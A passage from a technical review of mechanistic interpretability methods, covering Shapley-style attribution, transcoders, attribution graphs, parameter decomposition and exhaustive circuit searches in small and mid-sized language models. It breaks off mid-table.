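GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but a full set of interactions has a score for every subset of heads, which is too many to compute. One solution is to assume that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to estimate interactions among more than 1,000 features of a model's input, such as the words in a review, and acknowledges that the method can fail if the assumption is wrong. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) also assume that when a group of features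 has a large interaction, some smaller groups within it usually do too. They matched *SPEX*'s accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs.

Butler and colleagues then applied their method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions on US history. They worked on three layers at a time:

1. Set a random subset of the heads to zero and record the model's accuracy.
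2. Repeat with many other subsets, and train a set of decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads are on.
3. Extract the main interactions from the trees and use them to choose which heads to remove.

The pruned models did better on new questions than models pruned with a purely additive score for each head or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in late layers than in early ones. Because the experiment covered only three neighbouring layers at a time, it couldn't detect interactions between early and late heads.

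Some scores that use the Shapley formula aren't causal. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) gives each attention head a score that includes only its individual term and half of its pairwise terms. These scores divide up the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied the patterns are, so calculating them doesn't require removing a head or measuring a behaviour. They add up to the total only if the interactions among three or more heads are zero or cancel out.

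### Predicting ablations instead of dividing a total

If the goal is to know what will happen when components are removed, one can fit scores to that directly. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate many random groups of components, record the metric each time, and use linear regression to find the scores that best satisfy

metric ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the components left on

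The researchers made 100,000 random ablations of a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 filters, each time setting the weights of 5% of the filters (1,136) to zero. They measured the logit of the correct class minus the highest wrong logit, and each image had its own set of scores. They then compared the predictions from these scores with the results of new random ablations of the same size. The average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 when they instead added up the effects of removing filters one at a time.

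There is no reason to expect a network to be additive in this way, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores explain only about 42% of the variance. They were still good enough for some edits. Setting eight filters to zero reduced the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting its overall accuracy.

The regression also shows how these methods are related. Suppose a researcher runs the toy network many times, leaving each component on with probability p. The best linear fit then gives A a score of 1 − p, because A makes a difference only when B is off. If p = 0.95, the network is almost always intact and A scores 0.05, close to its removal score. If p = 0.05, almost everything is off and A scores 0.95, close to its restoration score. A's average score over all p from 0 to 1 is 0.5, which is its Shapley value.

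This last relation holds for any network. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every level of ablation, from one component removed to nearly all of them. Shah and colleagues' scores come from networks that are 95% intact, so they are better suited to predicting the effects of small ablations. Like single removals, though, they would give A and B almost no credit.

Shapley values are also not necessarily good predictors. Butler and colleagues report that in earlier tests on input features, SHAP, a popular method derived from Shapley values, had a negative R² when used to predict a model's output for different subsets of features, which means it did worse than guessing the average output every time.

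Arora and colleagues learn a ranking of the components instead of assigning each a share of the effect. At each training step, they choose a random number k, keep roughly the top k components on, and shift the others towards their values on a different prompt. They then adjust the scores to preserve the original answer. After one step, the expected scores match a weighted form of integrated gradients with the average subtracted, but further training optimises the ranking itself.

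Their method ranked first on a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. They point out weaknesses in the benchmark's score, which averages how much of the logit difference circuits of various sizes recover. A circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference can make up for others that fail, and large circuits dominate the result. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

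### Shapley values are averages of counterfactuals

Each term in a Shapley value compares two runs of the network that differ in one component. To calculate V(S), the researcher has to put something in place of every component outside S. Ghorbani and Zou used mean outputs, Dixit and colleagues left the experts' contributions out, and *Circuit Fingerprints* uses activations from a corrupted prompt. The four conditions determine how to divide the total, but not which replacement to use. So Shapley values depend on the replacement values, as single ablations do, and integrated gradients depends on its baseline in the same way.

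Averaging can add to the problem because half of the weight goes to comparisons in which more than half of the other components have been replaced, and the network may then be in a state that no input would produce. Ghorbani and Zou could ignore these cases because an image classifier with most of its filters missing has negligible accuracy. But a logit difference can still change in a network that no longer works, and those changes count towards the shares.

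The replacement value can matter a lot, as Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities show. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately were almost exactly additive, so Shapley values based on zeroing would be close to those effects and would divide the whole 27% drop among the neurons. If the replacement values came from other capital questions instead, there would be almost no drop to divide.

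## Can a network be split into a complete list of parts?

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide an effect among components the researcher has chosen, usually the architecture's heads, filters or experts. If the network's computations cross the boundaries between these components, even a perfect division may explain little. Some researchers have therefore looked for better components that together make up the whole network.

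### More features than neurons

In this research, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. If each neuron stood for one feature, a layer could represent only as many features as it has neurons, which is probably far fewer than a language model needs.

Many researchers think networks get around this limit through superposition, which means storing features as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Two neurons could store three features like this:

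| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three features P, Q and R can be drawn as arrows spaced evenly around a circle. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the results. When only Q is present, Q reads 1, and P and R each read −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the two false readings. When P and Q are both present, each reads only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel and every reading is 0. So superposition works only if few features are present at once.

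Neuron 2 responds to both Q and R, and ablating it would damage both. The measured effect would be real but wouldn't correspond to any one thing the network represents. Larger layers have room for many more features, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of only about 0.04.

Similarly, attention heads may be the wrong parts because a single mechanism may be spread across several of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a small language model with four layers of six heads each. One head in layer 1 gives most of its attention to the previous token, so a researcher going through the heads would probably label it a previous token head. But several other heads in the same layer also attend strongly to the previous token, so they may all be part of the same mechanism.

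### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, a researcher can try to learn the directions from data. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. Record the activation vector x at one place in the model, over many tokens.
2. Multiply x by a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, add a constant to each result, and set negative results to zero. This gives a long list of feature activations, f.
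3. Multiply f by a second matrix to get a reconstruction of x. Each column of this matrix is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant vector.
4. Adjust both matrices to make the following loss small:

loss = (distance between x and its reconstruction)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term pushes most feature activations to zero, so that only a few features are active on each token. The number λ sets the weight of this term. Some versions drop the term and keep only the k largest activations.

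A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so each of its features is a rule of the form "if the input contains this, add that". A cross-layer transcoder also lets a feature add to the outputs of all later MLPs.

Neither tool reproduces its target exactly. One can still write

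x = reconstruction + error

but this is true by definition, since the error is whatever the reconstruction missed.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers call the learned features a dictionary. To find out how much the reconstruction error matters, they replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability of the correct next token). A rise of 0.69 means the typical probability of the correct token has halved.

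In a recent test on the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, the researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP separately and then replaced the MLPs with them. Replacing one MLP raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to between 57% and 37% of its original value. With all four replaced, each later transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of earlier ones.

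Training the transcoders with those errors present brought the increase in loss down to 0.32 at best. But when the researchers fed these transcoders the original model's activations, which contain no errors, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. Cleaner input should have helped if each transcoder had learned what its MLP does, so the transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors.

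The second problem is that the list of features grows with the dictionary. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The same study compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. It found that 57% of the features in use in the smaller transcoder had more than one match in the larger one. Two features matched if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every training example would reconstruct the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about the model.

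Rare features have the opposite problem, because the dictionary may never learn them. Suppose that learning a feature reduces the squared error by 1 whenever the feature occurs. If it occurs on one token in 10 million, learning it reduces the average error by 0.0000001. Suppose also that splitting a common feature, which occurs on one token in 1,000, reduces the error on those tokens by 0.01. This reduces the average error by 0.00001, a hundred times as much. So when space in the dictionary is limited, training will favour splitting the common feature over learning the rare one, which is a concern for any safety argument that relies on every feature being listed. Rare features also appear in few training examples. The transcoders in the comparison above were trained on 500 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have appeared about five times.

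### Attribution graphs

Even an imperfect dictionary can help trace how a model reached one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this, developed at Anthropic, and applied it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. The method produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another on a particular prompt.

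The graph describes a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. There are two versions. As Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, the full version uses the transcoder's reconstructions as they are, while the local version adds the reconstruction error back so that every MLP output is the same as in the original run. The graph comes from the local version:

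1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record the active features and the error at each layer and token position.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalisation steps at the values they took in that run.
3. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one adds to the input of the later one. With step 2 in place, everything between them is linear, so this is just the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight.
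4. Add a node for each input token and each error, and calculate their contributions in the same way.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer, so that a person can read the rest.

Before the last step, the contributions to any feature or logit have the summation property:

input to a node = contributions from features + tokens + errors + a constant

Suppose features and tokens contribute 2.5 to a logit and error nodes contribute 1.5, for a total of 4. With a worse transcoder the split might be 1 and 3, but the total would still be 4. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would give a graph that adds up exactly, because the error nodes would account for everything the MLPs did.

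Anthropic's method has two scores for how much of the influence on an answer comes through named features rather than error nodes. Both ignore the signs of the contributions. The first traces influence back from the answer and gives the share that reaches the input tokens without passing through an error node. If 80% of the input to a logit comes from features, and 75% of the input to those features comes from tokens, this share is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The second score averages the non-error share over all the nodes, giving more weight to influential ones, so here it would lie between 75% and 80%. The first score is stricter because it multiplies the shares along a route, so ten steps at 80% each would leave only 11%.

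Fixing the attention patterns also leaves something out. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that position.

Neither score shows that the original model works the way the graph suggests. To test that, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model built from logical operations to show that a graph can be wrong even if the transcoder reproduces the outputs well. Suppose the model computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature for A that writes both B and C directly, which needs fewer active features than representing B separately. Training penalises active features, so it favours this solution even though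 it misses the step from B to C. Suppressing B in the original model would expose the mistake, but researchers relying on the graph would have no reason to look for B. The post also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

An MLP's output is an exact sum with one term per neuron, so a graph of neurons has no reconstruction error. The usual objection is that superposition would make such a graph too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons.

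The main task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms. The researchers ranked the neurons by attribution score, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their mean activations. They did the same with sparse autoencoder features, and treated the autoencoder's error as a possible part of the circuit.

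Two changes removed most of the advantage that autoencoders had shown in earlier work. One was to use the MLP's actual neurons, because the earlier work had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, before the second matrix mixes them, so there is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than output coordinates. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

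The second change was to replace the attribution method, which averaged gradients over ten steps, with RelP, which needs one backward pass. RelP fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values for the current input. This makes the model effectively linear around that input, much as in an attribution graph, and gives the scores the summation property from layer to layer. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb.

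The circuits are less compact when connections are counted as well as neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to recover just over 80% of the behaviour. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, and the researchers acknowledge that even the neurons alone are too many to interpret easily.

The researchers also repeated an Anthropic case study in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 with especially clear meanings and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For example,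 suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

This is good evidence that neurons can carry recognisable steps of reasoning. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and selected the factor separately for each group, and the other 234 neurons remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues show that few neurons are needed for these tasks, but each neuron could still do several unrelated jobs on other inputs.

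### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights a model already has, whereas autoencoders and transcoders approximate its activations with a new network of a different form. The first version made each part as large as the whole network, so 100 parts needed 100 times the memory. Researchers also had to guess how many parts would be active at once.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix W into pieces of the simplest possible kind:

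W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each product of the vectors U and V is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of its input with V and outputs U scaled by the result. There can be more of these pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition.

One can split a matrix into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so adding up to the right total is not enough. The pieces should meet four conditions:

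1. They sum to the network's weights.
2. Few of them are needed on any one input.
3. Any set that contains the needed pieces gives the same output as the whole network.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

To apply the second and third conditions, a separate network estimates the causal importance g of every piece on every input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full). The researchers then multiply each piece by a mask m:

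m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The masked weight matrix is m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … . If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the piece may be on, off or anything in between. If g is 0.4, the mask can range from 0.4 to 1.

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates together. It rewards masked models that give the same output as the original, and it penalises high values of g. Without the penalty, the easiest solution would be to mark every piece as necessary.

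### Why every combination matters

A decomposition can be spurious even if the output stays the same when all the unneeded pieces are switched off together. For example, one could make up a piece for each training example that produces the right output for that example, call it important only there, and add a last piece so that everything sums to the original weights. With only the "important" piece switched on, the output is correct on every training example, but the pieces amount to a lookup table and contain no information about how the network works.

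The third condition rules this out, because pieces made for other examples interfere with the output when they are also switched on, so they can't count as unneeded. The condition also lets a researcher combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should work on both.

The condition identifies pieces whose effects cancel, because removing only one of them changes the output, but it can miss pieces that duplicate each other. In the toy network, the set of A and C meets the condition because M stays at 1.5 whatever happens to B. The set of B and C meets it for the same reason. A method that also minimises the number of needed pieces will therefore list only one of A and B, as the ACDC search did, even though both are active.

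### Random masks and adversarial masks

No one can test every combination of values of r for thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues drew r at random at each training step, giving every combination some chance of being tested. This was enough to recover the known mechanisms in several toy models.

Testing random masks was not enough for a language model, because a harmful combination can be extremely rare. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unneeded pieces each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. The changes cancel when all the pieces are on, and they nearly cancel under random masks, which typically move the logit by about 0.3. Switching off exactly the 5,000 pieces that lower the logit would raise it by 50, but random sampling would practically never find that combination.

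*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by Goodfire researchers and collaborators in April 2026, adds an adversary that looks for such combinations. The adversary starts with some setting of r, calculates how changing each value would affect the error, and moves all the values in the direction that increases it. It repeats this step, always keeping the values between 0 and 1. If the error stays small under the worst possible combination, it stays small under all of them, so one search can replace an enormous number of separate tests.

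However, the search may not find the worst combination. Finding a combination that breaks the model proves that the decomposition fails the third condition, but if the search finds none, a longer or better search still might.

A perfect adversary would also be too strict. In the example above, the 10,000 small effects could be harmless interference between features in superposition, and most people would still say the network isn't using those pieces. The researchers therefore make the adversary use the same r for a given piece across a whole batch of test sequences, so that it has to find flaws that affect many inputs rather than exploit noise in one.

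### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

The researchers decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of the four-layer model. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these had some importance at each token position, or about 2% of the pieces in use.

The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which holds more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. The pieces also don't quite sum to the original matrices, so a remainder makes up the difference, much as an error node does in an attribution graph. But the method always gives the remainder an importance of zero, so the model has to work whether the remainder is switched on or off.

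The table shows how well the model predicts text without the remainder. The last column gives the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
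| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Loss improves slowly late in training, so these small differences in loss correspond to large differences in training compute. Measured by compute, the pieces that the method identifies as important reproduce a much weaker model than the original. In an earlier study, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

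The adversarial results are worse. They use the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, averaged over 128 sequences:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with enough search, the adversary can make the model much worse than uniform guessing while altering only pieces that are unnecessary according to the decomposition. The third condition clearly fails, at least in its strict form. The researchers expect that decompositions can be made much more robust, but they haven't settled how robust one needs to be. They suggest that it should withstand the combinations of ablations that someone might realistically perform.

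### Comparison with transcoders

For a given number of active parts, replacing the MLPs with the decomposition raised the loss less than replacing them with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way, to match the activations in each layer. But the decomposition had been trained on the final output, and when the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, its advantage disappeared. The best of these transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the decomposition.

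The decomposition was more consistent than the transcoders. It raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the researchers replaced one MLP or all four, and whether or not later layers received the errors of earlier ones. Transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on error-free activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when later transcoders received the errors of earlier ones.

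It also showed little feature splitting. As the number of available pieces went from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, compared with the 57% for transcoders. The third condition should produce this result, since narrow copies of a piece would interfere with one another when several were on. The length of the list therefore seems to depend on the model and not on how many pieces the researcher makes available.

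The pieces in attention layers help explain the previous-token heads. One query piece and one key piece in layer 1 are important on nearly every token and have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the interaction between them destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. Ablating a single head would have removed only part of this mechanism.

### Six pieces or 150

The researchers also used the decomposition to compare two ways of finding a circuit for one prediction. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest pieces that would preserve this prediction. They first tested the kept pieces only on their own, which left six pieces. They then searched again, also testing the kept pieces with the other pieces under random and adversarial masks, which left 150. The table gives the resulting probabilities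 of "her".

| Circuit | Other pieces off | Other pieces random | Other pieces set by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit still works if "lady" replaces "princess". It would do very well on the ordinary test of faithfulness, since it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does.

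But the adversary can destroy the prediction of "her" without changing any of the six pieces. They are enough to promote "her" when everything else is off, but they don't suppress the parts of the network that would predict other words. The 150-piece circuit includes much more of this suppression, but it is also incomplete, because the adversary still lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443.

A second example suggests that the adversarial test better reflects what the model does. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention pieces in layer 1 from the original model lowered this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same pieces from the circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed near 1, so the pieces seemed irrelevant. When the adversary set the pieces outside the circuit instead, the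 probability fell to 0.021.

The researchers think the same problem affects much of the work on circuits, including the 200-neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement, because most studies test a circuit by ablating everything else at once. Setting all other neurons to their means tests only one combination, and removing the circuit tests one more.

### One list or many

If the method had found the network's true parts, running it again should ideally give the same parts. The researchers trained the decomposition with five random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the pieces read from and 0.48 for the directions they write to. For whole pieces it was 0.28, compared with about 0.01 before training. The runs agree far more than chance would explain, but they don't produce the same list.

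Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way agreed much better between runs, with a similarity of 0.81, even though they are less faithful to the computation by other tests. Agreement is therefore not a good measure of accuracy by itself. The researchers suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, in which case a list of parts could be complete without being unique.

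A list of rank-one pieces also needs further work before it explains anything. Some mechanisms span several matrices, so researchers have to group the pieces. The current method groups only pieces that are important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism that reads from one word and acts at another. Researchers also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. Some pieces seemed to combine two unrelated computations, one for inputs along V and one for inputs in the opposite direction. To encourage these pieces to separate, the researchers added a penalty on pieces that are important very often, but they don't claim that it is the best choice.

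The pieces come from the original model's weights, but the method relies on a second network to estimate which pieces matter on a given input. That network's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and nobody has decomposed it.

Finally, a list of parts doesn't show how the parts interact. The researchers connected the parts into attribution graphs using gradients, which can underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Such a graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but one can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. That would require knowing how the parts combine inside each MLP's nonlinear function, which the researchers have only begun to study.

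## What appears when every subset of components is tested?

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model used an adversary because its thousands of pieces have too many combinations to test. Testing every combination is possible in a very small network, or in a small group of components inside a larger one. The few studies that have done so usually found several sets of components that could each produce the same behaviour.

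### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of what a network does. They trained networks on logic functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

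There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

These formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ. When both inputs are 1, both expressions in brackets are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. So one might expect to learn which formula the network uses by looking inside it.

The researchers' first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them:

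1. List every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output. Delete everything else and keep the subnetwork if it still computes XOR perfectly.
2. Go through the neurons of each remaining subnetwork, layer by layer, and look for logic gates that match their activations.

They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

A neuron can match more than one gate because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count activations above 0.25 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If we count only those above 0.75, it is an AND gate. The gates assigned to later neurons must also fit, which rules out some interpretations.

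In the second approach, the researchers first chose a formula, then looked for neurons that correspond to its intermediate gates. They tested each candidate match by replacing those neurons' activations with their values on another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas in this example but found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

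No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the second approach rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network in these larger runs.

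Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Networks trained on more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternatives, which could also reduce the number of explanations in language models. But there were still many explanations in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so it has at least that many.

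The counts are this large partly because the tests are lenient. A perfect circuit only had to work with everything else deleted, which is one of many possible states of the other components. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" passed a similar test but failed when an adversary set the other pieces. Some of the interpretations may also be compatible. A neuron with activations of 0, 0.5 and 1 carries the information for both OR and AND, so each reading describes part of what it does. Still, the study was meant to test whether the field's own criteria lead to a single explanation, and in these networks they clearly don't.

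### Every subset of twelve neurons

Goodfire's 2026 essay, *Neural networks are already clean*, argues that many individual MLP neurons are already interpretable. In its *Lion King* example, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". According to Yavuz, the essay doesn't report how the researchers settled on 18 neurons, how they removed them, or what effect removing smaller groups would have. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so he tested similar questions on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

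One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it takes two steps: the main character is Simba, and Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and kept the 10 or 11 that each model could answer with a clear enough margin. The experiment then went as follows for each question:

1. Ask the model only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and save its neurons' activations.
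2. Use gradients to estimate how far patching each neuron's saved activation into the full question would move the model from "Scar" towards "Simba". Patch the 300 neurons with the largest estimates, one at a time.
3. Select the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
4. Patch all 4,096 subsets of these 12 neurons and record the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba" each time. The answer flips if this margin becomes negative.

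| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer flips with all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, median question | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. Patching the selected groups did, but all 12 neurons were rarely needed, and on many questions two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

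None of the 12 neurons flipped the answer to the *Lion King* question on its own in any of the models. A researcher who patched them one at a time and looked only at the answer would have concluded that none of them mattered. Measuring the margin would have been much more informative, because the sum of the individual effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the margin between subsets, although a subset's actual effect was usually only about four fifths of that sum. Fewer than 2% of pairs clearly interacted.

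This near-additivity can explain the separate flipping subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the original margin is 5.5, any six neurons will flip the answer, and the 12 can be split into two separate groups of six. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but the flipping subset looks replaceable only when the original margin is smaller.

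Yavuz found a pattern like this across the three models. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. The link is exploratory because he chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing results from one of the models. If it holds, this non-uniqueness differs from the overdetermination of A and B in the toy network, where removing A changes nothing while B is on. These neurons each move the margin, and the alternative subsets appear when a threshold turns the margin into a yes-or-no result.

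The selection method may have made the effects look more additive than they are in the network as a whole. It favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Neurons outside the 12 might also flip the answer. Yavuz intervened only at the last token, tested at most 11 questions per model, and did not check the separate subsets by having the models generate text.

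It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to Simba. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin. Activations from the matching first step removed over 150%, but part of that effect must come from disrupting the original answer. The flipping subsets are therefore sufficient in the weaker sense that changing them is enough to shift the output, but they cannot answer the question alone.

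### Heads and edges in GPT-2 small

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a test of all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. It repeats the test on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. A subset counted as sufficient if its score reached 0.9.

GPT-2 small needed three heads to reach the threshold, while each of the other models needed two. The researchers also checked every single head and every pair among all 144 heads. They found no sufficient pair in GPT-2 small and exactly one in each of the other five models. The smallest sufficient set can therefore be unique, at least for a particular score and threshold, though there may be larger sufficient sets that leave out one or both of those heads.

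The same study trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect performance on the task doesn't determine even the size of the circuit.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for larger circuits made of individual edges. Their method learns which edges to keep, with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit already found. On the Mary-and-John task it found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289, that each gave the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Across 20 runs of the search, the circuits had an average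 accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these are alternative mechanisms, all active while the model runs normally. But their removal test makes redundancy like that of A and B in the toy network unlikely. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is disabled. In either case, the second circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that it can do the task inside the full model.

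The researchers then searched exhaustively within the 11 common edges for the smallest set that worked. Three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. The chain probably works because the head, with its other inputs set to zero, attends equally to every word. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. If so, this circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses most of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues traced.

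Removing these three edges from the full model in every combination gave a result that single removals would have missed:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
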